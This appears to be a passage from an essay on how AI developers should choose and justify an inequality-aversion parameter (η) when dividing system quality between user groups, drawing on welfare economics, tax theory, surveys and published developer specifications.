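They also ran the purchasing experiment on survey answers from 3,130 real Americans, whose opinions the AI model predicted much less evenly. In the Midwest, the average score was 0.43, and the worst-off tenth averaged 0.24. An η of 6 gives the lower score almost four times the weight of the higher one, even after adding 0.5 to both. Moving from the first setting to the second raised the worst-off tenth's score by 0.9 to 3.3 points in the four regions and lowered the overall average by about half a point or less. The second setting again changes the target group's weight too, but the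 extra weight hurt the worst-off tenth in the persona experiments, so the higher η probably caused the gain.

To test whether better labels led to better models, Ding and colleagues trained language models on the purchased and guessed labels and measured how well they predicted new preferences. In the two collections where they compared four combinations of settings, each measure varied by at most 0.13 points between combinations for personas the models had trained on. Choosing labels with their method, instead of at random or where the AI model was most uncertain, made a difference of at least 0.37 points. For these models, finding the most informative labels mattered more than the value of η.

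The value η = 6 corresponds to ρ = −5, the lowest value Ding and colleagues tested. They varied ρ from 1 down to −5 in steps of 0.25 and used the two ends for their main comparison. Their general reason for negative values of ρ is a theorem that a sufficiently low ρ leads the program to the allocation with the highest minimum score. But if there are 77 personas with equal weights, and the minimum score is 0.870 under the best allocation and 0.869 under the next best, the theorem guarantees this result only when ρ is below about −6,000. The theorem supports caring about the worst-off, but it doesn't determine whether η should be 3, 6 or 60, so the experimenter has to choose.

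### How often a value comes with a reason

Other researchers vary η without choosing a value for it. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study how many clarifying questions an assistant should ask before it answers. Answering questions takes the user effort, but without them the assistant has to guess, and its guesses tend to suit the majority.

Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as liked and the rest as disliked. A user's utility was 10, minus 0.3 for each question and 1 for each wrong guess. The best number of questions was 4 at η = 0, 9 at η = 5, and 10 at η = 10. After four questions, a user with typical tastes might get 8.8, while a user the assistant guesses wrong about twice gets 6.8. Asking all ten questions gives everyone 7. A judge who cares mostly about the worst-off prefers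 asking all ten, although average utility is lower.

In the theoretical version of the model, the best number of questions can go up at first as η rises and then fall back to none. This is because a question is penalized as much as a wrong guess, and however many questions the assistant asks, some user could disagree with every remaining guess and end up with zero. Park and colleagues recommend no particular value of η and describe it as a way to reflect different ethical or policy priorities.

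In these four research projects on AI systems, only Heitzig and Potham argue for a specific number, and their argument supports any higher number equally well. Four projects are a small sample, but Kim and colleagues similarly wrote that much of the wider literature takes p as given. A paper that tests a method doesn't need to justify its value of p. Pardeshi and colleagues needed some value to see whether their program could find it, and Ding and colleagues needed two settings far enough apart to compare. The lack of a reason becomes a problem when a developer takes the number from such a paper as a sensible default.

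Copying numbers can go wrong even when each one had a purpose in its original setting. For the two assistants, the threshold is 1.54, so Heitzig and Potham's η of 2 favours the even version. If the company also adds 0.5 to every score, as Ding and colleagues do, the threshold rises to about 2.85 and the same η favours the uneven version.

The η of a system already in use is harder to determine. Park and colleagues point out that many leading chatbots now ask clarifying questions, so their developers have struck some balance between users with common tastes and users with unusual ones. But η can't be inferred from the number of questions alone. On the sushi data, a designer with an η of 5 could choose an assistant that asks nine questions, and so could a designer with an η of 0 who thinks answering questions is almost no burden.

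## Whether observed behaviour is evidence of the right value

Even if a company knew for certain that its country's income tax implied an η of 1.5, it wouldn't follow that the company should use 1.5 in an assistant. The estimate describes what a government does, and the company wants to know what it ought to do itself. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740 that a conclusion about what ought to be doesn't follow from premises that only describe what is. Anyone who takes η from behaviour therefore needs a further premise connecting that behaviour to what is right.

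Kelleher describes the same gap in the dispute over discounting. Most philosophers and some economists object that people's largely self-interested borrowing and spending can't settle a moral question about fairness between generations. Kelleher thinks economists' only viable reply is that they aren't trying to settle that question, only to set out what people's present preferences imply. The company can't give that reply, because it has to choose which of its two assistants to release.

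### Moral information in institutions

Observed behaviour could be evidence of the right η if institutions contain moral knowledge. Many people have argued over the income tax for decades and lived with the results. If most of them were trying to be fair, and their mistakes roughly cancelled out, the η implied by the tax should be a better guide than one person's reasoning. Del Campo and colleagues accept a cautious version of this. They argue that existing policies aren't necessarily bad, and that policies that emerge from a democratic process may reflect what people want for their society. But the assumption they call "heroic" is a large one, because every policy we observe could be ethically bad, and copying its η would then perpetuate the mistake.

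Averaging cancels mistakes only if they go in different directions. Suppose the right η is 1, so a dollar should count a tenth as much for someone who consumes ten times as much as the typical person. If rich people's political influence leads legislators to count that dollar double, its weight is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and an economist infers an η of 0.70. If the rich have similar influence everywhere, averaging estimates from 20 countries still gives 0.70. The economist could correct for undue influence, but that requires a view about how much influence the rich should have had.

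Distrust can bias the estimate too. Del Campo and colleagues note that if voters think their government is corrupt, the estimates may partly measure that distrust. Voters with an η of 1.5 would approve a transfer to people with a fifth of the giver's income if at least 9 percent of it arrived. If they expect officials to steal half of whatever is left after the other losses, they will insist that at least 18 percent remain before the theft. An economist who doesn't know about their suspicion will infer an η of about 1.07.

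A defender of revealed values can answer that we should choose the evidence carefully. A tax schedule that several governments have publicly defended is better evidence than a hurried budget deal, and a choice by someone with nothing at stake is better evidence than one by someone who stands to gain. This is a good answer, and the British Treasury's reviewers selected their evidence similarly. But publicity and impartiality are ethical standards, so anyone who uses them to select evidence is already judging behaviour by principles.

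Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, gives a different reason to start from what people want. Economists often assume welfare functions that are remote from the varied preferences of the society they study, and sometimes they pick one that supports a policy they already favour. Philosophers disagree with one another, and they argue for their own welfare functions whether or not the public shares their views. On this view, evidence about the public is useful even if institutions have no special moral insight, because it limits the analyst's freedom to choose a welfare function. That limit is weak for η, because published revealed values range from about 0.2 to more than 3, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can usually find a study that supports it.

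Manski's argument also makes it harder to summarize people's views in one number. People care about the distribution of outcomes in different ways, and some value certain actions regardless of their consequences. Someone might vote for a progressive tax because they think large fortunes come from unfair dealing. An economist who estimates inequality aversion (η) from that vote would mistake a belief about how people got their money for a preference about how much of it they should have.

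### Consistency between programmes

Even someone who thinks existing policies have no moral authority might want a new policy to match them. Del Campo and colleagues' other reason for studying revealed values is that two programmes that weight the same people differently waste opportunities to help them.

Suppose a housing programme and a parks programme serve the same two groups, one with incomes of $10,000 and the other with incomes of $40,000. The housing officials use an η of 2, so a dollar of benefit counts 16 times as much for the poorer group. The parks officials use 0.5, so it counts twice as much. Both have shifted benefits towards the poorer group until the last dollar that group gained was only just worth what it cost the richer group. That cost is $16 in housing and $2 in parks, so the government can make the following small changes.

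| Change | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Housing shifts towards the richer group | −$1,000 | +$16,000 |
| Parks shift towards the poorer group | +$1,000 | −$2,000 |
| Both changes together | $0 | +$14,000 |

The richer group gains $14,000 and the poorer group loses nothing. The government could make both groups better off by shifting the parks a little further. This is an improvement at any η, so the inconsistency is wasteful whatever the right value is.

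The gains run out once both programmes give up the same amount to get a dollar to the poorer group, which could be anywhere from $2 to $16. If that amount is $5, the shared η is 1.16. The shared η depends on how quickly each programme's costs change and on how the two groups divide the gains, neither of which has much to do with fairness. A government whose programmes all used an η of 0.1 would also be consistent.

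A government that wants to be consistent with its existing policies must also choose which policy to match. Del Campo and colleagues consider a country that is twice as rich as another and could spend $100 on climate policy to benefit the poorer one. At an η of 2, the spending is worthwhile if the poorer country gains at least $25, and at an η of 1 it must gain at least $50. A project that delivers $30 is therefore worthwhile at 2 but not at 1. A government could cite some income tax schedules to defend the higher value, or its aid budget to defend a value of 1 or less.

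We need a reason to trust one programme more than the other before we can decide which to revise. The principle that all human beings count equally is a reason to revise the aid budget, but not necessarily the donors' inequality aversion, η.

The programmes may not conflict at all. *Redistribution for Realists* (Liscow 2022) cites evidence that people judge each area of policy separately. Many are reluctant to redistribute through taxes and cash transfers but willing to do so through transport, food and housing. Some of this may be confusion. But people may also be what an older paper by the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser calls "goods egalitarians", who think everyone should have certain necessities and care less about unequal incomes. Such a person could use a high η for housing and a low one for parks, and could object to the changes in the table because they leave the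 poorer group with worse homes.

For a company, the consistency argument is strongest when applied to its own products. If its translation tool uses an η of 2 and its tutoring tool for the same users uses 0.5, the company can probably adjust both so that everyone benefits. Copying the η of the national income tax doesn't offer this gain, because it comes from changing both programmes together and the company can't change the tax.

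### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Another reason to look at the tax system is opportunity cost. If a government can help the poor more cheaply through taxes, it shouldn't choose a worse programme to help them. Hylland and Zeckhauser's *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (1979) showed that this can hold even though taxes discourage work.

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes that cost the same. There are as many poorer people as richer ones, and the table shows what each person gains.

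| Policy | Each poorer person | Each richer person | Total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme that favours the poor | $60 | $20 | $80 |
| Programme with the larger total | $20 | $100 | $120 |
| Larger total plus a $60 tax transfer | $80 | $40 | $120 |

With the tax transfer, everyone is $20 better off than under the programme that favours the poor. The tax may lead people to work less, which would lose part of the $60. But the programme that favours the poor discourages work too, because anyone who moves from the lower income to the higher one loses $40 of benefits. The policy in the last row also costs that person $40, so the reward for earning more is the same.

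Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that, for certain programmes, the government should choose the one with the largest total net benefit and redistribute through taxes alone. The proof covers programmes whose total benefits don't depend on how income is distributed and whose benefits to each person depend only on that person's income. It holds for any social welfare function, so a government with an η of 5 should choose the same programme as one with an η of 0.5 and then tax people differently. If the result applied to an AI system, its developer could have it maximize total monetary benefits and leave the choice of η to the tax authorities.

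In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy*, Kaplow (2004) argues that the tax system doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose everyone values a larger police force at 1 percent of their income, and the government pays for it with an additional 1 percent income tax. Someone who earns another $100 pays $1 more in tax but also gets $1 more of value from the protection, so their incentive to work is unchanged. If the police cost less than the tax raises, the government can return the surplus and make everyone better off.

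Hendren would replace the unweighted total with one that uses the weights implied by American taxes, about 1.15 for the poorest earners and 0.65 for the richest. The two methods agree when a programme changes how much people work by the same amount as a tax cut of equal value, because the analyst can then count the effects on tax revenue for both the programme and the tax cut, or for neither.

Hendren's (2020) lecture slides, *Topic 2*, ask whether to adopt a policy that the rich would pay $1.50 to have and the poor would pay $0.50 to prevent. With the American weights, the gain counts as about $0.98 and the loss as about $0.58, so the policy passes. Compensating the poor through the tax system would cost the rich about $0.88, which is less than the $1.50 they gain. But if the rich are ten times as rich as the poor, a judge with an η of 1.5 who expects no compensation would reject the policy,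 because the gain to the rich would count for less than a $0.05 gain to the poor, who lose $0.50.

The tax comparison works best when a programme and a tax cut would help the same people, because comparing them then requires no η. Hendren's calculations suggest that housing vouchers in Chicago did slightly less for their recipients than a tax cut of the same cost would have. An American job-training programme may have done more than an equally costly tax cut, partly because trainees later earned more and paid more tax. Hendren warns that the estimates are uncertain and only illustrate the method.

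### When taxes don't compensate

The argument is much weaker if nobody actually changes the taxes. Hemel (2025), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, points out that traditional cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses without weights, ignores the cost of redistribution. In the example from Hendren's slides, the policy would pass such an analysis even if the rich gained only $0.80, although compensating the poor would cost them $0.88. Hendren's weights correct this, but Hendren concedes that the claim that everyone can benefit arguably applies only if the government makes the transfers.

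In Manski's example from research on criminal justice, moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one can pass a test that adds up what people would pay, because rich people can pay more for safety. In Kaplow's example, a tax that rises with income offsets the rich people's larger benefit, but without such a tax the poor neighbourhood loses police and gets no compensation.

Kaplow proposes evaluating a policy in two steps. The analyst first assesses it together with a tax that would cancel its effect on the distribution, then assesses the difference between that tax and the one the government will actually use. This makes it easier to see whether experts disagree about policing or about redistribution, though the second step still depends on η. Kaplow also suggests, as a first approximation, that a single policy won't predictably change how much a country redistributes in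 the long run. Liscow's evidence makes that doubtful, since voters who judge taxes separately from other policies may not adjust taxes to offset a programme. Hylland and Zeckhauser say that if governments made the two kinds of decision independently, people who want redistribution should pursue it in both.

A company can't tax its users, but it can charge them different prices. Suppose a full unit of assistant quality is worth $100 a year to everyone. The uneven version is then worth $30 more than the even version to each speaker of the major language and $15 less to each speaker of the minor language. If the company releases the uneven version, charges major-language speakers $20 more and charges minor-language speakers $20 less, they end up $10 and $5 better off, respectively. The company wouldn't need an η to justify that. If it charges everyone the same price, the opportunity-cost argument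 gives it no reason to ignore the loss to minor-language speakers.

The argument weakens further when the users live in different countries. Hendren's weights depend on the local tax system, and he cites estimates for France that put the weight on the highest earners close to zero. No tax system covers both Americans and Zambians, so the closest alternative is foreign aid. When 94 percent of American aid to Zambian schools was lost, delivering $1 that way cost about $17. If that were the only channel, the cost of delivery alone would justify a weight of up to 17 on benefits to Zambians, and a channel that lost less would justify a lower weight. Either weight would reflect the cost of delivering aid, not how much anyone ought to care about Zambians.

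Benefits that vary among people with the same income are also a problem, because taxes can't correct for those differences. Hylland and Zeckhauser conclude that a government that prefers equality should accept a smaller total benefit to reduce them. In one of their examples, every available programme reaches only half the people at each income. If the total benefits are similar, the government should choose a programme that mainly benefits the rich and compensate the poor through taxes, because the poor are less able to bear the risk of being left out. Kaplow notes that police protection may matter more to physically vulnerable people, whatever their income, which could justify providing more of it.

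*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) allows people to differ in their tastes as well as in their ability to earn. It finds that governments should still leave markets for goods alone, provided those tastes meet certain conditions. Two users of an assistant with the same income can get very different quality from it because they speak different languages. A government could in principle tax people by language, but it seems very unlikely to do so to make up for a company's choice of assistant. Unless the company compensates its own users, it still needs a value of η.

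### Where ethical judgements come from

The prescriptive approach doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is", because it starts with claims about what is fair. But people who defend those claims often appeal to the same sort of judgement that surveys collect. Dasgupta's case against an η of 1 depended on how absurd the implied saving rate seemed, and Okun put his leaky-bucket question to readers before researchers used it in surveys.

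If the wording of a question can move Finnish respondents from below 0.5 to above 3, it can probably influence philosophers as well. A philosopher who imagines taking money from a particular person may settle on a lower value than one who compares two whole societies. Philosophers do have time to consider both descriptions, notice that their answers conflict and ask why, whereas survey respondents usually answer once. That is a reason to give careful judgements more weight, but they are still the same kind of evidence as survey answers.

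Ethical principles also allow a wide range of values for inequality aversion, since most set only a lower bound. Manski complains that philosophers often classify policies as just or unjust without allowing for degrees, and list several rights without explaining which takes priority when they conflict. This is little help to a developer who has to enter a number. The prescriptive approach is right that behaviour alone can't justify a value, but in practice it also relies on judgements about cases to choose one.

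### Letting behaviour and principles correct each other

Since neither source is reliable alone, we can use each to correct the other. We start with some principles and some judgements about particular cases, look for conflicts, and revise whichever we have less reason to believe, until the two agree. John Rawls called this agreement reflective equilibrium.

Suppose a principle supports an η of 2. If a giver has $100,000 and a recipient has $10,000, a transfer is acceptable at this value even if 99 percent of the money disappears, so that the giver loses $1,000 and the recipient gets $10. Most people would probably object, and their objection may count against the value. Someone who would accept a loss of at most 80 percent has an η of about 0.7.

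But the objection might not come from a view about inequality. People also dislike waste and taking money from someone who already has it. We can remove both concerns by supposing that an unexpected surplus could provide either $1,000 for the richer person or $10 for the poorer one. An η of 2 treats these as equally good. If $10 still seems far too little, the objection counts against an η of 2. If the choice now seems closer, part of the objection was about waste or taking, and we should give it less weight.

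Evidence about behaviour helps show how much priority for the worse-off a given η implies. At an η of 2, a dollar counts 100 times as much for a person with a tenth of the income. If a 1 percent gain does everyone equal good, a dollar does the poorer person 10 times as much good, so priority for the worse-off has to supply another factor of 10. British saving data imply that marginal utility falls faster, by 1.58 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption. If that holds across this range and consumption is proportional to income, a dollar does the poorer person about 38 times as much good, and priority only has to supply a factor of 2.6. Someone who thought an η of 2 was extreme might reconsider after seeing this, without changing their ethical views.

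Principles can correct behaviour in the same way. Many of the Finnish respondents rejected the leaky transfer but chose the more equal wages. Someone could show them both answers and ask what makes the cases different. If they say that workers deserve fair pay, their answers are consistent, and η was the wrong way to describe them. If they can't find a difference, they have a reason to change one of the answers.

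One objection is that two people who start with different convictions can each reach a stable view and still disagree about η. That seems true, and the method doesn't promise a single answer. A more practical worry is that a company can revise whichever judgement is inconvenient. It can limit this by writing down its judgements about test cases before calculating which product they favour.

The designers of the two assistants might first consider a small trade: how much quality they would take from the major language to add 0.01 to the minor one, starting from the uneven version's scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If they would take at most 0.03, their η is about 1.35, and they should release the uneven version. But they might also compare the two versions directly and feel sure that the even one is better. That judgement requires an η above 1.54, which means accepting a loss of about 0.035 in the small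 trade. They then have to give up one of the two judgements or the assumption that η is the same at every level of quality.

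## Who decides under each approach

The designers of the two assistants could agree on a value for η without asking any users. Nordhaus criticized the Stern Review for something similar. In a passage that Kelleher and Wagner quote, he accused the Review of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and expecting the world to use whatever values its authors found persuasive.

Nordhaus called this "Government House utilitarianism", a phrase the philosopher Bernard Williams had used for a ruling elite that governs by a utilitarian theory its subjects don't know about or don't share. A Government House was the official residence of a British colonial governor. The complaint is both that the rulers keep their reasoning secret and that nobody gave them the right to rule by it.

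### The charge against a developer

Stern printed δ and η in a public report, so the complaint about secrecy doesn't apply to him. The complaint about authority applies only partly, because governments were free to ignore the report. Both complaints apply more strongly to a developer who sets η in a machine objective. The company doesn't have to disclose the number, which takes effect as soon as the system is released. If the company chooses 1 instead of 2, speakers of the minor language get help that scores 0.4 instead of 0.55, and they couldn't tell why from the assistant's answers. They could switch to a competitor, but people who speak a minor language probably have few to choose from.

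The company can answer the complaint about secrecy by publishing its η. It should also publish the choices that other values would have led to, since Nordhaus complained that the Review hadn't seriously considered rival ethical views with very different implications for climate policy. If the company publishes both versions' scores and the threshold of 1.54, a reader with an η of 1 can see that they disagree with its choice, and two readers with values of 2 and 5 can see that they would choose the same version.

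Another reply is that a calculation with η in it is only advice. Kelleher and Wagner distinguish a ranking from a recommendation in this way, and point out that the Stern Review didn't maintain the distinction. The Review admitted that its welfare function left out some ethical considerations, such as whether the process was fair, yet it concluded that strong action was "clearly warranted". For a developer, the reply works only if someone who didn't do the calculation can reject the result.

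The company can also promise to revise η later. That makes the choice less of an imposition, but early mistakes can affect later decisions. If speakers of the minor language give up on a bad assistant, the company's next survey of its users will include fewer of them.

Publishing, debating and revising a value does not settle who should approve it. Supporters of the descriptive approach seem to answer that society has already decided and the analyst only reports the decision.

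### The choices inside a description of society

Seth Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that this answer is mistaken. Before analysts can describe society's view, they have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Each decision requires a value judgement. Baum applies the same three headings to the prescriptive approach, which he thinks has two possible interpretations.

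| Approach | Standing | Measurement | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, in its common form | People alive now | What they do in markets | One dollar, one vote |
| Prescriptive, elitist reading | The experts who run the analysis | What those experts say they favour | However the experts reach a decision |
| Prescriptive, populist reading | People alive now and in the future | Assumptions about how strongly people want extra consumption | One unit of preference strength, one vote |

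Nordhaus's charge relies on the elitist reading. On the populist reading, Stern could reply that the Review gave a say to future people, who have none in the market.

Market prices respond more to people with more money, so they are an odd way to find out how much extra weight the poor should get. Suppose ten people have $1 million each to invest and ninety people have $10,000 each. The ten own 92 percent of the money. If their η is 1 and everyone else's is 2, the average weighted by wealth is 1.08, while the average per person is 1.9. The company would release the uneven assistant if it used the first average and the even one if it used the second. This example is simplified, since market prices don't average people's values this neatly.

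Baum's conclusion that the two approaches are equally descriptive and equally prescriptive seems too strong. A later paper on AI systems that learn their ethics from people, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020), allows that designers who use society's views may impose less of their own, though they can't avoid imposing some. Designers have to settle standing, measurement and aggregation before such a system can start learning, so it can't spare them from making ethical decisions, though some may hope it will. Baum compares this to the history of voting in the United States, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Even a process that can change its own membership depends on who belonged to it at the start.

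Designers can also make these decisions without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many other people didn't want. In effect, users got more votes the more often they talked to it. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that methods for aligning AI with human values tend to combine different people's views, often implicitly.

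### From a survey to a number

Suppose the company asks ten members of the public a leaky-transfer question instead of choosing η itself. The answers of the five who speak the major language imply values of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. Those of the five who speak the minor language imply 1, 1.6, 2, 2.5 and 5.

The company could have asked only its paying customers, who might all speak the major language. It could also have shown people the two versions side by side. Suppose this would have doubled every answer, a much smaller effect than the one in the Finnish survey. The company also has to choose between the median and the mean answer.

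| Who answers | Question | Median η | Mean η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major-language speakers | Leaky transfer | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Everyone | Leaky transfer | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Major-language speakers | Side by side | 2.0 | 1.96 |
| Everyone | Side by side | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The threshold is 1.54, so the company releases the uneven version in three of the eight cases and the even version in the other five. In all eight, it could truthfully say it had used the value people gave.

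Choosing between the median and the mean partly means choosing how much influence each person has. The median gives the same result as a vote in which everyone applies their own η to the two versions. The mean gives more influence to people with extreme answers. In the second row, if the answer that implied an η of 5 had implied 2 instead, the mean would have been 1.4 and the company would have released the other version. The two British estimates for life satisfaction, 0.48 and 0.62, also differ because one uses the median and the other the mean.

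Anyone who knows how the company will use the answers has a reason to exaggerate. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's combined values to bias the AI systems that follow them. The company could do this too, by running several surveys and reporting the one it likes. Baum recommends using ethics to tell good influence from bad and governance to act on the difference.

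A company that infers η has much less control over it than one that chooses the number directly, if the company fixes the sample, the question and the averaging method before it sees any answers, or lets an outsider fix them. Inferring η loses this advantage without such a safeguard, because the company can then get almost any value it wants.

### People missing from the data

Each source of evidence gives some people a say and leaves others out.

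| Source of η | Who has a say | Who has little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates and saving | People with money to save or borrow | Poor people, future people |
| Income tax | Legislators and the people who elect them | Non-voters, children, foreigners |
| Foreign aid | Donor governments | The people who receive the aid |
| Opinion surveys | Adults who agree to take part | Children, foreigners, people the researchers screen out |
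| An official's past decisions | The official | Everyone the decisions affect |
| Ethical argument | Whoever judges the argument | Everyone else |

In climate policy, the data often leave out the people with the most to lose. *We must discount, but how much?*, an article from Shaping Tomorrow's World, points out that climate change will most harm the poor, often in developing countries, who have no influence on market interest rates. Future generations can't resist what people decide today.

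Baum gives a similar example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They enjoy the shorter journey, while everyone else bears most of the harm from pollution. One study Baum cites found that a car's energy use per mile can vary by 13 percent depending on its programming. An assistant that learned η from its current users would also leave out people who avoid it because it serves them badly.

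People who have no say in η can still count fully in the objective. A hospital, for example, can give a baby's health full weight without asking the baby about inequality aversion. Leaving people out of the decision matters most when those who decide have different interests or views. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, but Baum thinks excluding children may do little harm, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. Future people have no advocates as reliable. A proxy could represent them, but the designer would have to choose the proxy and decide how many votes to give a population that could vastly outnumber the living.

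Taking η from an income tax doesn't give a company the authority of the legislature that passed the tax. The legislators voted on tax rates, not on η, which an economist calculated later with a method they may never have heard of. Nor did they approve a rule for dividing an assistant's quality between language groups. Many of the assistant's users may also live in other countries, where nobody could vote for those legislators.

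The current legislature could pass a law that adopts the inferred level of inequality aversion for AI systems. The estimate would then be the legislature's reason for choosing that number, and the authority would come from the new law.

### Comparing the possible deciders

Besides the developer, the decision could go to a regulator or legislature, the people affected, or an organisation that deploys the assistant, such as a hospital or school.

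| Who sets η | Knowledge | Accountability | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the scores and what improvements cost | Mainly to owners and customers | Earns more from users who can pay more |
| Deploying organisation | Knows its own users and what they need | To its clients and funders | May favour its largest or cheapest group |
| Regulator or legislature | Depends on developers for data | To voters and courts | Faces lobbying, and foreign users can't vote |
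| Affected people | Know what good and bad help is like for them | To nobody | Gain or lose directly from the choice |

The developer has the best information but also a strong financial interest in the result, which is a reason to have the developer supply the scores and someone else approve η. Approving η alone may achieve little, because a developer required to use an η of 2 could still release the uneven version by adding 1 to every score, which raises the threshold to about 4.15. A regulator who wants to control the outcome has to control both η and the scores.

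Legislatures may not want to be so precise. Manski notes that the United States Constitution refers twice to "the general Welfare" but never defines it. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted society to supply the value judgements and economists to work out the consequences, but society's instructions were so vague that economists ended up guessing at the welfare function themselves. A law that told developers to be "fair to all users" would likewise leave the choice of η to the developers.

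A simple vote among the affected people wouldn't measure their inequality aversion, although letting them decide sounds the most democratic. If everyone votes for the version that serves them better, the result depends only on the size of the groups. If 60 percent of users speak the major language, the uneven version wins, even if every user would have chosen the even one as an impartial judge.

*Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proposes asking people about inequality as well as about what they want for themselves. It uses Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people dislike being behind others and, to a lesser degree, being ahead. The program maximizes the sum of people's utilities after subtracting these dislikes from each.

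Take one speaker of each language. The uneven version has a total score of 1.3 and a gap of 0.5, and the even version has a total of 1.15 and a gap of 0.05. If the minor-language speaker's dislike of being behind is α and the major-language speaker's dislike of being ahead is β, the even version wins when

1.15 − 0.05(α + β) > 1.3 − 0.5(α + β)

which means that α + β must be above one-third. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the even version wins. But if the major-language speaker claims not to mind being ahead, the sum falls to 0.3 and the uneven version wins, which raises that person's score from 0.6 to 0.9. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to get truthful answers.

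The loss in total utility provably grows at most in proportion to how strongly people dislike inequality, however many people take part, but the loss to a single person can grow with the number of participants. The method gives people real influence on the objective, although the designer still chooses which attitudes they can express and adds up the results with equal weights.

A panel of people who speak neither language would have less at stake. Its members would need someone to explain what help at 0.4 is like, and someone would have to choose the panel. Such a panel may still be the fairest way to get an impartial answer for an assistant used in many countries, since no single legislature represents all its users.

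### What developers' specifications say

Two major developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document now rests on five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people's ability to make their own choices, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These descriptions don't specify how much more a gain should count for someone who is worse off. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

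Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists values for the company's model, Claude, to weigh against one another "in no particular order". They include equal and fair treatment of all individuals, protection of vulnerable groups, individual wellbeing, and the benefits of innovation. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should also consider how many people are affected and how vulnerable they are. These passages support giving some priority to vulnerable people, but they don't quantify it.

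The constitution also advises Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best response for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could misuse them. This requires weighing the interests of many users against those of possible victims, again without a formula.

Neither document tells a company how to divide quality between language groups, since both mainly guide how a model acts. There are good reasons to prefer judgement to a formula. Anthropic cares more about whether Claude can act ethically in a particular situation than about its ethical theorizing, and someone using judgement can consider things that η leaves out, such as rights and responsibility. But outsiders can't check a trade-off that nobody has stated. If the company with two assistants used Anthropic's list, it could defend the even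 version by citing equal treatment or the uneven one by citing overall benefit.

OpenAI has considered something close to Nordhaus's charge. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also agrees with Baum that people would still have to make value judgements if models were more intelligent, because intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs are right.

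OpenAI publishes the document, collects public feedback and revises it. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Anthropic also publishes its constitution, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, and says that people outside the company and several Claude models contributed to it. These practices address the complaint about secrecy but only partly address the complaint about authority, because outsiders can give feedback but cannot reject the result.

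OpenAI and Anthropic both let others make some decisions within limits. OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models control their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does but doesn't let them turn it against users' basic interests. Decisions about η could be divided in a similar way. A legislature could set a minimum of 1 for essential services, and a hospital could choose 2 for its patients because it knows how poor advice affects them. The developer would publish the scores and the value of η it uses everywhere else.

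### Authority and correctness

Whether someone has the right to set η is a separate question from whether they set it well. A legislature could properly vote for an η of 0.1, and its citizens could accept the law while arguing that the value is far too low. Conversely, an excellent argument for an η of 2 does not give a philosopher the right to build that value into other people's software.

People who want a machine to follow society's views often treat the two questions as one. Baum separates the procedural reason, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, from the claim that large groups make better decisions. The second reason is circular unless the standard for "better" comes from outside the group. Anyone who has such a standard is already relying on an ethical view, and could ask directly which η it supports. The procedural reason needs no such standard, but it doesn't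 ensure that the group's η is a good one.

If disagreement about the right value is permanent, combining the competing views may be better than waiting for one to win. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) proposes this for discount rates, as a third approach alongside markets and ethics. For η, the simplest version would be an average. If a utilitarian recommends 0, a supporter of solidarity 1.2 and a supporter of the stronger proportional transfer principle 2.5, the average is 1.23. Adding a fourth adviser who recommends 4 raises it to 1.93, and the company releases the other assistant. Whoever chooses the advisers therefore has much of the power over the result, and needs some authority to make that choice.

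For most AI systems, no legislature, regulator or panel has been asked to set η. The company can't avoid the choice by waiting for one of them to act, because releasing neither assistant would leave both language groups without help. It therefore has to pick a value that nobody has authorised. That value might still be good, but the company has more reason than a legislature would to publish it and let someone else overrule it.
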